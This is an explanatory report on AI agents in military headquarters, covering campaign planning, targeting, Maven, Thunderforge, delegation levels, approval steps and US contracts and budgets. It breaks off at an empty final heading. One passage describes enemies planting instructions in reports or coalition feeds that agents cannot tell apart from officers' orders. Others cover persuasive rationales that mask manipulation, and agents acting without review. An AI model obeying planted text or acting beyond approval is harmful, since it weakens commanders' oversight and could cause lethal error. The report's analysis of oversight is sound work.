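# AI Agents in Military Headquarters: Campaign Planning, Targeting and Staff Work

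## How headquarters plan operations and what an AI agent is

AI agents in military headquarters are programs that do parts of a staff officer's work. They gather reports, draft plans, propose targets, match units to tasks and, in some versions, send out the resulting orders. The US Army was experimenting with AI software for this kind of work by 2020, and since 2025 vendors have sold some such systems as agents, which carry out tasks as well as draft text. In June 2026 the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, launched Agent Network, a program in which agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised rigorous testing and oversight. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented test practices to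 see whether such a promise can be kept, and concludes that the known methods support, at best, narrow claims about how an agent will behave in service.

The debate over AI agents in military headquarters is about how much they execute and how much they only draft, whether the officers who approve their output can really check it, and whether they help headquarters decide sooner. Following that debate requires some idea of what a headquarters does.

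### The operational level and the staff

Military thinkers divide war into three levels. Strategy sets the aims, and tactics concerns how units fight particular battles. At the operational level, between the two, headquarters plan and coordinate campaigns across a theater, a region large enough to hold many battles, ports and air bases. In the United States, the senior headquarters at this level are the combatant commands. Each is in charge of all American forces in a region, as Central Command is in the Middle East, or for a function such as transport. The U.S. Army War College's *AY27 Campaign Planning Handbook* (2026), a primer for officers who write theater strategies and campaign plans, focuses on these commands and on the joint headquarters directly beneath them, which combine several services.

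The commander makes the decisions, and the staff, sometimes hundreds of people, does nearly all the work before and after them. American joint staffs label each section with a J and a number. Intelligence (J-2) works out what the enemy has and what it may do. Operations (J-3) runs what is happening now and over the next few days, while plans (J-5) works on operations that are weeks or months away. Logistics (J-4) provides fuel, ammunition, spare parts and transport. Other sections handle areas such as personnel and communications, but these four matter most for planning.

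Much of the work is passing information from one desk to another. To get more ammunition, for example, artillery units report what they hold, what they have fired and what they expect to need over the next 24 to 72 hours. Logistics officers check the reports, ask around for stocks and trucks, write the order, and arrange deliveries with every unit whose ground the convoys will cross. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, note that staffs coordinate all this by voice, email and chat, and that the unit reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate.

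### From a problem to a written order

US forces use a standard seven-step method, the joint planning process, to get from a problem to an order. It is described in Joint Publication 5-0, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* lists as the keystone document for joint planning. Suppose that Washington tells a combatant command to get an armored brigade to a threatened ally within a month.

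1. Planning initiation starts the clock. The commander issues initial guidance, usually with a warning order that tells subordinate units to begin preparing.
2. In mission analysis the staff works out the task, facts, limits and assumptions: which ports can take tanks, whether a neighboring state will allow overflight, what the enemy might do about it. The product is a mission statement, along with the commander's intent and sharper guidance.
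3. Course of action development produces several candidate plans, each with a written statement and a sketch. One might send everything by sea through a single large port, another might split the brigade between ship and rail. Each has to be feasible, and they have to differ in substance.
4. In course of action analysis the staff plays each candidate against the enemy's likely moves, turn by turn. This is wargaming, and out of it come refined candidates, with their weak points and the moments at which the commander will have to choose.
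5. Course of action comparison scores the candidates against criteria such as speed and risk. The product is a recommendation, often with a scoring matrix behind it.
6. Course of action approval belongs to the commander, who accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation. The product is one approved course of action.
7. Plan or order development turns that choice into a document. A plan waits for a contingency; an operation order directs units to act.

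Park, Shim and Kim (2026), who write from South Korea's defense ministry, a university and the state defense research agency, count the steps differently. Their paper, *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, divides planning into four parts: mission analysis, then the development, analysis and choice of courses of action. They use "automating the course of action" to mean automating all four. They also point out that the plan depends heavily on an early estimate of what the enemy will do, so an error there passes into the maneuver plan and from there to the troops. The commander who approves the plan is reviewing several layers of other people's work and cannot redo it.

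The sequence is not compulsory either. Since January 2019 the Joint Chiefs have described joint doctrine as official advice, with the commander's judgment paramount in all situations. A headquarters that let software draft, wargame and compare its courses of action in an afternoon would not necessarily be departing from doctrine.

Targeting follows its own cycle. The commander sets objectives and gives guidance on what forces may strike. Intelligence officers find and develop candidate targets, and the staff ranks them by priority. Specialists then match each target with a weapon and an effect, since disabling a building temporarily requires a different weapon from destroying its contents. The commander approves the list and assigns forces, crews plan and carry out the strikes, and analysts assess the results to inform the next cycle. Deliberate targeting covers targets the staff knows about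 early enough to plan for, which in an air campaign means a 72-hour cycle. Dynamic targeting covers targets that appear unexpectedly. Aircraft can handle only a few of these because, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out, few aircraft wait on call.

### One dull task, three kinds of software

A decision-support system is software that gathers data and gives information or recommendations to a person who decides. The best-known American one is the Maven Smart System ("Maven"), a Palantir-built platform that the US military uses to combine intelligence, manage targets and plan. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first experimented with Maven in August 2020 and, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report, had made it a central part of its targeting by 2022. Every combatant command had licenses for it by early 2026. A chatbot answers typed requests with text. An AI agent is software built on an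 AI model that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing and using tools to do so.

The difference is clearest in a routine task. Every morning the logistics section in the example above must give the commander a one-page movement summary showing which units and cargoes moved in the past day, which are late, and how the delays affect the plan.

A decision-support system collects the positions of ships, trains and convoys in one table and marks the late ones in red. A logistics officer reads the table, telephones the port about a missing ship and writes a summary. With a chatbot, the officer pastes in the night's reports, asks for a summary and has a draft in seconds. The draft is based on those reports, so it may omit the ship if the port's report never arrived.

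An agent gets the job once, as a standing instruction. Before six each morning it queries the transport databases. If the port has not reported, the agent sends it a request and compares the answer with the ship tracker. It then writes the page. It may store a note that this port reports late and send the request earlier the next day. If the headquarters has given it the means, it can also post the page to the commander's briefing and rebook the trucks that were going to meet the ship.

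Richard and colleagues describe the components of an AI agent in general terms. A model interprets the situation and chooses the next action. It can call tools and use a memory that persists between sessions, and an operator can direct or override it through an interface. If there are several agents, an orchestrator divides the task among them and combines their results. Drawing on a 1995 definition by the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, they look for a system that runs without direct human intervention, responds to changes around it, takes initiative toward an objective, and communicates with people and other systems. They treat agency as a matter of degree. That seems right, and it makes labels such as "agent" and "chatbot" unreliable, since many chatbots now call tools too.

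"Decision support" is hardly a more precise label. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define AI decision support by six functions: it ingests data, generates insights suited to each user, lets users build their own displays and reports, automates steps that carry out a decision, shares its knowledge base, and interfaces directly with other military systems. Automating those steps goes well beyond supporting a decision. Software that meets this definition may be able to send an order straight to an artillery unit's computer, and a buyer can't tell from either label whether it does.

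### Five levels of delegation

The five-level scale below is more useful here than a label. It rates what a system does by itself in a given task, so one product can be at several levels at once. The examples for levels 1 to 4 follow Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who describe some as existing functions and others as possible ones.

| Level | What the system does by itself | Example in a headquarters |
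|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieves and summarizes | Condenses essential information into a summary for each section |
| 2 | Drafts | Keeps an ammunition order up to date, ready for an officer to review and send (a proposed extension of Maven) |
| 3 | Recommends and ranks | Ranks threats for a corps artillery officer and suggests which units could best engage them |
| 4 | Executes after approval | Maven sends target data and fire orders to artillery units once a person approves |
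| 5 | Executes within preset limits unless stopped | Adjusts priorities and resources between command levels without waiting for a request (an imagined case from Richard and colleagues) |

Levels 1 to 3 all produce words or pictures that someone then has to act on, by writing the order, calling the unit or typing coordinates into the artillery's own computer. Retyping is slow and causes mistakes, which is why Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco favor direct connections between systems. But it also gives a captain a chance to notice that a grid reference is wrong. Level 4 removes this step, so approval is the last thing a person does before the order takes effect, and any checking has to happen by then.

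Planning can lose something similar. In one scenario from Richard and colleagues, separate agents model supply, strikes and intelligence collection. Each returns a sound plan, but the plans may assume different positions and timetables for the same forces. Staff sections had a chance to catch such conflicts when they coordinated with one another, and an orchestrator that coordinates for them removes that check.

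The step from level 3 to level 4 matters because a bad recommendation can mislead a commander but changes nothing on the ground until someone carries it out, while a bad order at level 4 needs only a click to take effect. Level 5 is more drastic, and it has old precedents in weapons. Operators of the Patriot and Aegis air defense systems of the 1980s could switch on a mode that engaged incoming missiles automatically. For headquarters work, the table's example of level 5 is imaginary, but Maven's fire orders are a real use of level 4. It is harder to establish how much other staff work has moved from level 3 to level 4.

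### Approval, records and what a person can check

An approval step is a point in a workflow where a named person must accept, change or reject an output before it takes effect. An audit trail is the stored record of the information a system received, what it did and recommended, and who approved it. If an agent proposes rebooking forty trucks, the approval step is the screen where a major can approve, change or refuse the proposal. The audit trail should let an investigator later see which ship report the agent retrieved, what it recommended, and whether the major changed anything.

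Officials tend to answer worries about such systems by saying that a human decides. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in a March 2026 post quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI tools can turn processes of hours or even days into seconds. Both statements can be true, but having a human decide doesn't establish what information that person could see, and the speed Cooper describes may leave little time to examine it.

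Richard and colleagues argue that to serve as a real control, an operator needs an accurate understanding of how the system behaves, awareness of the situation, the authority to intervene, and time. They imagine software that proposes moving units around a theater. One proposal transfers a maintenance unit between two support areas. Another pulls away the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. The two could look much alike on a list of pending reassignments, and the software adds to the list at its own pace, however few officers are on shift. In another of their scenarios, an agent keeps the picture of a naval task group current from one watch to the next. It passes on its inferences together with actual observations without marking which is which, so the relieving officer can approve or reject what is on the screen but cannot tell how much of it anyone observed.

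A high approval rate is ambiguous because the rate rises both when the software improves and when officers stop reading, whether from overload or from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Approval without a check that could have led to rejection is rubber-stamping, and it means that even a level 3 system is in effect making the decisions. Richard and colleagues therefore want headquarters to count rejections and record the reasons for them. They base their argument on the known properties of agents and on older research into human operators, but they ran no tests of their own, so for now it should be treated as a well-founded concern rather than an established finding.

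Review by humans alone has also missed errors. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco observe that errors persist despite large staffs and rigorous procedures. The useful comparison is between what officers can check with an agent in the workflow and what they checked without one.

### Evidence and secrecy

The evidence includes technical descriptions, contracts and policy documents, studies of planning staffs at work, laboratory experiments, accounts of exercises and wars, audits, test methods and models of how long decisions take. Secrecy limits nearly all of it, and outsiders cannot tell what share is classified. Park and colleagues write that security restrictions make the maturity of automated planning systems hard to assess. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who have studied Maven directly, still describe their knowledge of current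 systems as limited, partly by classification and partly because the number of such systems is growing so quickly. Richard and colleagues drew their test practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, and warn that classified programs may already have closed gaps that look open from outside. Even the full list of US joint doctrine is available only with a military access card. The lack of a public example of a level 5 agent in a headquarters is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

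## How agentic planning systems are built

Because of classification, less is publicly known about how headquarters use this software than about how it is built. Palantir publishes manuals for outside developers, the contractor Scale AI has described its planning agents in a promotional paper, and researchers in South Korea and Brazil have published designs. In all of these systems, AI models use a store of data about forces and places, and much of what they can do depends on that store.

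### The data layer

A headquarters keeps its records in many databases, and one may list a port by name while another uses a facility number. As a result, staff officers spend hundreds of hours pulling readiness reports, timetables and the load limits of bridges and seaports from aging, incompatible systems, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (March 2025).

Palantir's remedy is an "ontology", a model of the organization in which each unit, ship or target has a digital object that gathers what the databases hold on it. Palantir's *The Ontology system* compares objects to nouns and the actions that change them to verbs. An object has properties, such as a location, and links to other objects. In an example from Palantir's defense documentation, a unit needs 20 night-vision goggles. The need becomes a separate object, a "materiel requirement", which carries the identity numbers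 of the unit and the item. When goggles arrive, an event object records the change under the same two numbers. Software can then look up the goggles and find every unit that still lacks them.

The ontology also includes actions and rules about who may take them. According to Palantir's *Why create an Ontology?*, an agent can use a tool only if it has access to the objects, properties and links that the tool works on. The agent's permissions come from a human user or from a defined project. These limits are partly a safeguard, since an agent working for a logistics officer cannot open intelligence files that are closed to the officer.

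It also limits what the agent can do. If a crane's record lists it as working, the agent will plan to use that crane. If no object represents a wreck in the harbor, the agent may still find the wreck in a written report and mention it in a draft, but it can't attach a salvage order to the wreck until someone creates the object or lets the agent create it. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies*, a U.S. Army War College study with Maven among its cases, likewise stresses the need for clean, structured data and the difficulty of collecting it across formats and classification levels.

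Palantir's published defense model covers targeting far more thoroughly than mission planning. For targeting, it has object types for target lists, aimpoints, munition effects, collateral damage and much else. For mission planning, it has only one, "Operation", and it has no published type for a course of action or a planning assumption. A headquarters can add its own types, so this is only weak evidence that the ready-made material suits a targeting cell better than a campaign planner.

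### The agent layer

Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) divides an agent into five layers: data, reasoning, tools, memory with orchestration, and testing. In the reasoning layer, the agent repeatedly interprets the situation, acts, observes the result and updates its plan.

The language model at the center only produces text. Some of that text is tool calls, such as a query for all ships due at a port this week. Each call names a function and supplies its inputs. Ordinary software checks the call against the agent's permissions, runs it and returns the result to the model as text. Retrieval similarly searches a document store for relevant passages and adds them to what the model reads. Memory consists of stored notes that the agent can load later. In Scale AI's version, the orchestrator gives each agent only the access it needs.

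Because everything reaches the model as text, an instruction hidden in a document can look much like one from an officer. Scale AI warns that an agent cannot reliably tell the two apart, and that an enemy could plant such instructions in reports or coalition feeds. Its paper is less consistent about the written reasoning that models produce. It lists this reasoning among the features that make its alerting agents a trusted partner, but later cautions that a convincing rationale can mask manipulation or error. The caution seems the better guide, and it means that reading an agent's explanation is not enough to check its work.

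The model is also the easiest part to replace. Maven ran on Anthropic's Claude until a contract dispute led the Pentagon to remove it. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Maven had switched from Claude months earlier, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael said that users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster. Such a swap can leave the data, tools and permissions unchanged but replace the component that chooses among them, so tests of the old model are weak evidence about the new one.

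### Maven's tools and its path to a strike

The fullest public account of Maven is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published in June 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The report draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents, which list six baseline functions: managing the battlespace, managing targets, using AI to plan and carry out deliberate operations, detecting objects by computer vision, helping to release intelligence to allies, and providing generative AI. In 2024, Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources.

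Three of the tools openly rely on language models. Maven Threads lets users analyze documents they upload, which is work at levels 1 and 2 of the delegation scale. Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants equipped with an organization's own information and tools. Their level depends on those tools, which the description does not name. Maven Logic is a no-code tool for building, testing and releasing functions that call a language model. If staff officers can use it to create their own functions, what Maven does may differ between headquarters, and a central list of its functions would soon be out of date.

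Machine-Assisted Disclosure handles the slow process of deciding which intelligence allies may see. It tracks policy, processes requests and includes a policy library that runs on a language model. It also offers "auto-disseminating releasable products to partner networks". An approval step matters here because a headquarters cannot easily take back a document once an ally has it, but the description does not specify whether an officer approves each release.

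Targeting in Maven runs from detection to strike on one screen. Computer-vision models find possible targets in satellite images or drone video and mark each with a yellow box. A user selects one, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, then orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this process used to take eight or nine systems, and people moved detections between them by hand.

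CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting without losing analytical rigor, but it reports no measurement of rigor. CSIS says a recommendation algorithm ranks strike assets, and does not connect that algorithm with the language-model tools. The part of Maven that leads most directly to physical effects may therefore not involve an agent, meaning software that chooses its own steps. There is little public evidence of agents closer to the strike. A Palantir demonstration from 2023 showed planned features, and a company blog post from March 2026 described an agent that took in drone detections and recommended next steps.

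### Thunderforge

Scale AI leads Thunderforge, a prototype for campaign planning, under a contract from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley. The solicitation called for software that could process large volumes of information, draft plans and orders, and wargame courses of action and compare their risks, according to a March 2025 summary in DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*. Anduril's Lattice platform shares the data. Breaking Defense expected the language models from Microsoft and Scale AI to extract details from reports and write drafts for officers to review.

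The agents also critique war plans. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, a repost of a 2025 IEEE Spectrum article, describes several that do this across different military domains, running analyses in parallel and flagging weaknesses that the planners missed. Indo-Pacific Command tried some of these functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025, before the planned links to internal databases and simulators were in place.

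By January 2026 Scale AI was building Thunderforge around simulators. The design has three layers: an interface where planners type questions in ordinary language, agents that call other software and combine the answers, and a set of validated simulation models. One of the first is SAFE-SiM, a model from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that simulates campaigns from the seafloor to space faster than real time. Today the military relies on specialist analysts to run hundreds of such models. A run can take days, and staffs often drop modeling first in a crisis. Thunderforge's agents are meant to set up the run, read the output and write a report, after which other agents can change some variables and start another run by themselves.

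This could make simulation a normal part of planning, which would be a gain. But a thousand runs only test a plan within the ranges someone has set for the variables. If every run uses the same wrong figure for port capacity, the results won't reveal the error. Scale AI expects the analysts to move on to harder problems, yet they are also the people most likely to notice when someone uses a model in conditions it doesn't suit.

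In the published design, the system only generates options for a planner or commander to choose from, which is level 3. Scale AI also describes "living plans" that agents would keep revising from live sensor data, but says this is not yet a capability.

### Two designs on paper

Park and colleagues propose an architecture that follows doctrine step by step and uses a different kind of model for each step. A language model extracts the assigned tasks from the higher headquarters' order. Vision models read images, other models read text and sensor data, and a fusion step merges their outputs into a map of the enemy. A simulation then runs the candidate plans against the enemy's most likely plan and compares them by probability of success, expected losses and reliability. Park and colleagues reject a single model that goes straight from raw data to a plan, because a commander could not trace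 where its advice came from.

Park and colleagues' map draws observed enemy units with solid lines and uses dashed lines for unseen units, whose positions a generative model estimates. This detail is worth copying because it addresses the problem of the relieving naval officer who cannot tell inference from observation. Their simulation is weaker because they suggest that one model could both predict the enemy's plan and evaluate friendly plans against it, so a single misjudgment of the enemy would distort both the prediction and the evaluation.

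*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for the Brazilian forces built around an orchestrator and specialized agents, each with a restricted set of tools. A human must approve any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems, and the design excludes autonomous offensive action. Agents have the most freedom with administrative data, such as logistics and maintenance records. At the operational level, they may propose courses of action, which the commander must approve.

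Those two types of work could be hard to separate. Booking a truck looks administrative, but during a campaign it determines which unit gets ammunition. Braga and colleagues are more helpful on evaluation. They want a prototype's testers to report how often people override it and how long approval takes, as well as how quickly it produces options. They also propose scoring its recommendations against courses of action written by experts, which would mark down a good idea that the experts had missed.

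Neither design has been fielded. Park and colleagues report no working version or trial, and the Brazilian team lists a prototype as future work.

### What vendors leave out

The accounts of real products have a different weakness: most come from companies with something to sell. They describe what a system can do when it works, but not how often tool calls fail, how many officers use a function, or which settings a particular headquarters has chosen. Scale AI calls agentic systems "mature applied technologies ready for immediate use", but elsewhere in the same paper describes agents for planning as nascent and the standard measures of AI reliability as immature. Claims can also become broader as they are repeated. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing Breaking Defense, reports a 36% time saving in mission analysis, while Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*,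 a sponsored page, applies the figure to strategic and operational planning time in general.

No vendor has published the log of a real planning task. The closest is Palantir's story about a fictional surgical mask maker that loses a supplier. The military example below combines parts of that story with parts of the other designs.

### A worked example: reopening a port

A storm sinks a small freighter in the entrance channel of a port that supplies an army corps. The commander asks for options to reopen the port to military cargo within ten days. A planner types the request into the system.

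| Agent call | What the log should hold | Where a person could approve |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator restates the request and splits it into tasks | Request, requester, model version, permissions in force | Planner confirms the task and deadline |
| Data agent fetches the port's record and linked records for berths, cranes, cargo and engineer units | Every query, every record with its date, any refusal of access | Port engineer confirms key figures |
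| Retrieval agent searches damage reports and the host nation's port agreement | Search terms and the passages found | Planner adds missing documents |
| Drafting agent writes three options: clear the channel, unload onto barges offshore, or use a second port | Each draft with its assumptions | Planner accepts or corrects the assumptions |
| Simulation agent runs the cargo flow for each option | Simulator version, inputs, number of runs, results, failed runs | Analyst accepts the inputs |
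| Critic agent finds that two options need the same tugs | The objection and any change to the drafts | Planner settles the conflict |
| Orchestrator compares and ranks the options | Criteria, scores and the page the commander saw | Commander chooses |
| Action agent prepares the salvage order, truck bookings and new berth times | Each proposed change, who approved it and when, the reply of each receiving system | Named officer approves each change or the whole batch |

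This log is fuller than the ones vendors promise. Palantir says its software automatically records when someone made a decision, which version of the data they used and which application they made it in. It is unclear whether such records would be enough for a later review.

Suppose the port's record gives the channel depth as 11 meters, which was true before the storm. Divers have since measured 6 meters over the wreck, but their survey is attached to an email that no agent can search. The cargo ships need 9 meters, so the drafting agent proposes to bring them in at once and remove the wreck later. Every simulation run supports this, and the critic agent raises no objection because it reads the same record. The option reaches the commander at the top of the list with a high score.

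The log holds everything an investigator would need, including the date on the depth figure, but the commander sees a ranking and has little reason to ask about it. A port engineer who checked the key figures at the start would probably have caught the error in a minute. An approval step for data and assumptions near the beginning can therefore be worth more than one at the end, which is the step officials usually mean when they say that a human decides. But eight approval steps would take up much of the time the agents save, so a headquarters has to choose among them.

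If the system can only read from other systems, its work ends with the ranked page. Officers then write the salvage order, phone the port and book the trucks, and the harbor master is likely to tell one of them about the wreck. If the agent also has permission to write to those systems, it prepares all of this itself. Palantir's software can first stage the changes in a "scenario", a sandboxed copy where reviewers see the consequences before one click sends them out.

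The receiving systems may not all act on that click at the same time. In the surgical-mask story, the warehouse system gets its update through a direct connection, while the production planning system gets a file that it processes later. At the port, the trucks could get new orders before the berth times are updated. A wrong entry also spreads, because other agents will treat the new arrival times as fact. An officer who spots the mistake can reverse a database entry in seconds, but has to contact a ship that has already sailed.

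By default, the mask maker's agent can only stage its actions for a person to review, even one as minor as changing the status of a work order. The company can also let well-tested agents complete an action without review, and it can widen or narrow that freedom at any time, with immediate effect in every workflow. Palantir compares an agent to a new team member who gets more responsibility as colleagues gain confidence in its work. That is reasonable for routine jobs such as rebooking trucks, where a staff sees hundreds of results. Ports rarely need reopening, so a staff would have to gain that confidence from exercises or other tasks. This does not show that Maven or Thunderforge allows agents to skip review. In software built this way, though, a headquarters could move a task from level 4 to level 5 by changing a setting, without a new purchase that outsiders could notice.

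## What US contracts and policy documents say

Purchases and orders usually leave a public trace, though a change in software settings may not. Since 2024 the Pentagon has released contract announcements, budget books and an AI strategy, and reporters have obtained some of its internal memos. These documents are good evidence of what officials wanted, budgeted for and allowed, but poor evidence of practice, such as whether planners use the licensed software or whether the experiments officials ordered worked. Few of the documents specify how much the software may do by itself, so placing them on the five-level delegation scale takes some interpretation.

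### The contracts of 2024 and 2025

In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir for Maven, worth up to $480 million. Palantir executives told reporters that the work would start with Central, European, Indo-Pacific, Northern and Transportation Commands. In May 2025 the department raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 because it expected more demand, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

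The $1.3 billion is a ceiling, and the department may order far less, though people often quote it as the price of Maven. CSIS adds that the contract whose ceiling passed $1 billion in May 2025 did not include work on the Maven Smart System until that fall, and that the wider Maven program also pays for other things, such as automatic target recognition. The two accounts are not fully consistent, and some of the $1.3 billion may be for software that planners don't use.

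The contract announcements give no delegation level. They concern access to a platform whose functions run from level 1 to level 4.

The Defense Innovation Unit awarded the Thunderforge contract for AI planning software in March 2025. According to DefenseScoop, it said Indo-Pacific and European Commands would get the first versions for three kinds of work: campaign development (designing a series of operations that together achieve an aim), theater-wide resource allocation (dividing scarce resources such as transport aircraft, missiles and port space among competing units), and strategic assessment (judging whether a campaign is achieving its purpose). The Defense Innovation Unit planned to extend the software to the other combatant commands if it met expectations. It did not disclose the contract's value, according to Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia*.

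The drafts that the solicitation called for are at level 2 and the comparisons are at level 3. The solicitation called for speed without loss of "rigor and human judgment". The award announcement also promised "automated workflows" but did not describe any. In resource allocation, software that advises sending the last free tanker aircraft to Guam is at level 3, but if it also rewrites the tanker's schedule once a colonel approves, it is at level 4. The announcement does not show that the Pentagon was buying level 4 software. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who led Indo-Pacific Command, had told a conference a month earlier that his headquarters already used a large language model, and that AI was "not a replacement for human decisions".

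In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop agentic workflows in a variety of mission areas. That phrase fits every level from 1 to 5. CSIS notes that Anthropic's contract renewed and expanded existing work, since Palantir had announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks. By mid-2026, after the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon also had agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI and Google to supply models on those networks.

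The contracts from these two years show that the Pentagon wanted agents and had arranged to pay for them. Only the Thunderforge contract specifies the planning work the agents were meant to do.

### The January 2026 strategy

On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth sent the department's leaders and the heads of the combatant commands a six-page strategy for becoming an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). The strategy set up seven "pace-setting projects". Each had to hold a first demonstration with its intended users within six months.

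| Project | Aim | Delegation level the wording suggests for headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Find, test and spread new ways of fighting with and against AI | None; it mainly concerns tactics |
| Agent Network | Develop and try out agents for battle management and decision support | 3 and 4, with 5 left open |
| Ender's Foundry | Speed up AI-enabled simulation | 3, if staffs use it to compare courses of action |
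| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years | None; it concerns weapons development |
| Project Grant | Replace static deterrence with "dynamic pressure" | Unclear |
| GenAI.mil | Give commercial AI models to three million military and civilian personnel | 1 and 2 |
| Enterprise Agents | Write a playbook for building and deploying agents in administrative work | Not stated; routine tasks could reach 5 |

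Agent Network has the widest remit. Hegseth wanted agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. Taken literally, the phrase goes beyond advice, because executing a kill chain includes firing a weapon. The intent therefore reached at least level 4. However, the same sentence describes the purpose as battle management and decision support, and in January it authorized only "development and experimentation".

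Hegseth also told each military department, combatant command and defense agency to name, within 30 days, at least three more projects that would follow the same pattern. The eleven combatant commands alone could add more than thirty projects, and the memo names none of them. Each commander had to appoint an officer to lead AI adoption. Exercises that do not meaningfully include AI now face a funding review, which gives every headquarters a reason to include it.

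The department's metrics may shape these systems more than the project descriptions do. Hegseth ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to track how fast each project deploys its software and how long operations take with it, and to make those figures a focus of the monthly reports. The office must also measure how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions. Those results will largely decide which efforts get money in future, so a program manager who wants funding next year needs users soon. Hegseth does not ask anywhere in the public text for a count of the recommendations that officers rejected or that turned out wrong, which Richard and colleagues want headquarters to keep.

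Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a model's behavior matches what people intend. He also wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. If vendors keep to that schedule, a headquarters could get a new model before anyone has finished testing its agents on the old one.

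The memo's six public pages contain a good deal about speed but no rule about who must approve what an agent proposes. Other directives cover human judgment, and Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo. Classified annexes may contain more.

### Maven's new status and the 2027 budget

Two months later, on March 9, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a program of record by the end of September, which would give it its own line in the defense budget and a place in the department's five-year spending plan. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) describes the four-page memo, in which Feinberg tied Maven to the Pentagon's long-running plan to connect all its sensors, weapons and commanders in one network. He wanted "AI-enabled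 decision-making" at the center of it. That is level 3 on the delegation scale, since someone other than the AI still makes the decision.

A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the new status could, in theory, turn Maven from software that shows commanders the battlefield into software they use to direct forces, and called these "two fundamentally different things". They are different, but the change had begun before the memo took effect. Cameron Stanley's public demonstration that same month already went from detecting a target to ordering action against it. The demonstration may have flattered the product, and a former official dismissed it as an extended Palantir commercial, but it presented level 4 as something the department was proud of.

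Feinberg's memo contains almost two dozen tasks and is mostly about who is responsible for what. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, had to hand Maven's administration to the Chief Digital and AI Office, and the Army took over the contracts. According to Manson (2026), *Pentagon to push AI battlefield integration with focus on Maven*, the department also expected to extend access quickly at regional headquarters. Feinberg promised rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability, which suggests he thought both needed work.

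Emelia Probasco, a co-author of *Beyond Targeting*, told DefenseScoop that the armed services needed Maven to become a program of record as a signal that it was time to organize training and maintenance. She did not think Maven needed the status to survive, but said it had no formal training because it lacked that status. If so, tens of thousands of people were using the Pentagon's main AI platform before the services had a standard way to teach it. She also thought Maven had grown so fast because it had so little structure, and worried that the new status might stifle it. If she is right on both points, the department would have to choose between a tool that staffs like to adapt and one whose users have all learned the same checks.

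The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (April 2026) includes $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related battle management platform. That is about 4% of the $58.5 billion the department requested for AI and for connecting its forces. Most of the rest, $46 billion, is for computing infrastructure.

DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) reports on the budget line that pays for Maven licenses. The department planned to spend about $103 million on it in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in 2026. For 2027 it requested more than $2 billion, roughly eight times the 2026 figure, and it expects to request over $1.9 billion every year through 2031. Congress may cut the request, but planning five years of spending at this level suggests that officials don't regard the software as an experiment.

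More than $1.5 billion of the 2027 request would widen access to Maven for the "Joint Force AI-Enabled Headquarters initiative". Its title is the closest in the budget to the subject of agents on military staffs, but a Pentagon spokesperson declined to tell DefenseScoop what the initiative is. According to the budget papers, the money would pay engineers to connect new data sources and "digitize workflows", and would let other companies build applications that run on Maven. This description fits workflows at either level 3 or level 4.

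The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) separately requests another $500 million for the pace-setting projects to "automate Department processes", including cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing, and maintenance and sustainment. The money depends on a bill that Congress had not passed when the department made the request. The wording could cover an agent that writes an intelligence report, which is at level 2, and one that orders a spare part within a spending limit, which is at level 5. The budget's plainest language about automation concerns work such as intelligence reporting and maintenance, while the department describes its targeting software as helping people decide.

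### Agent Network

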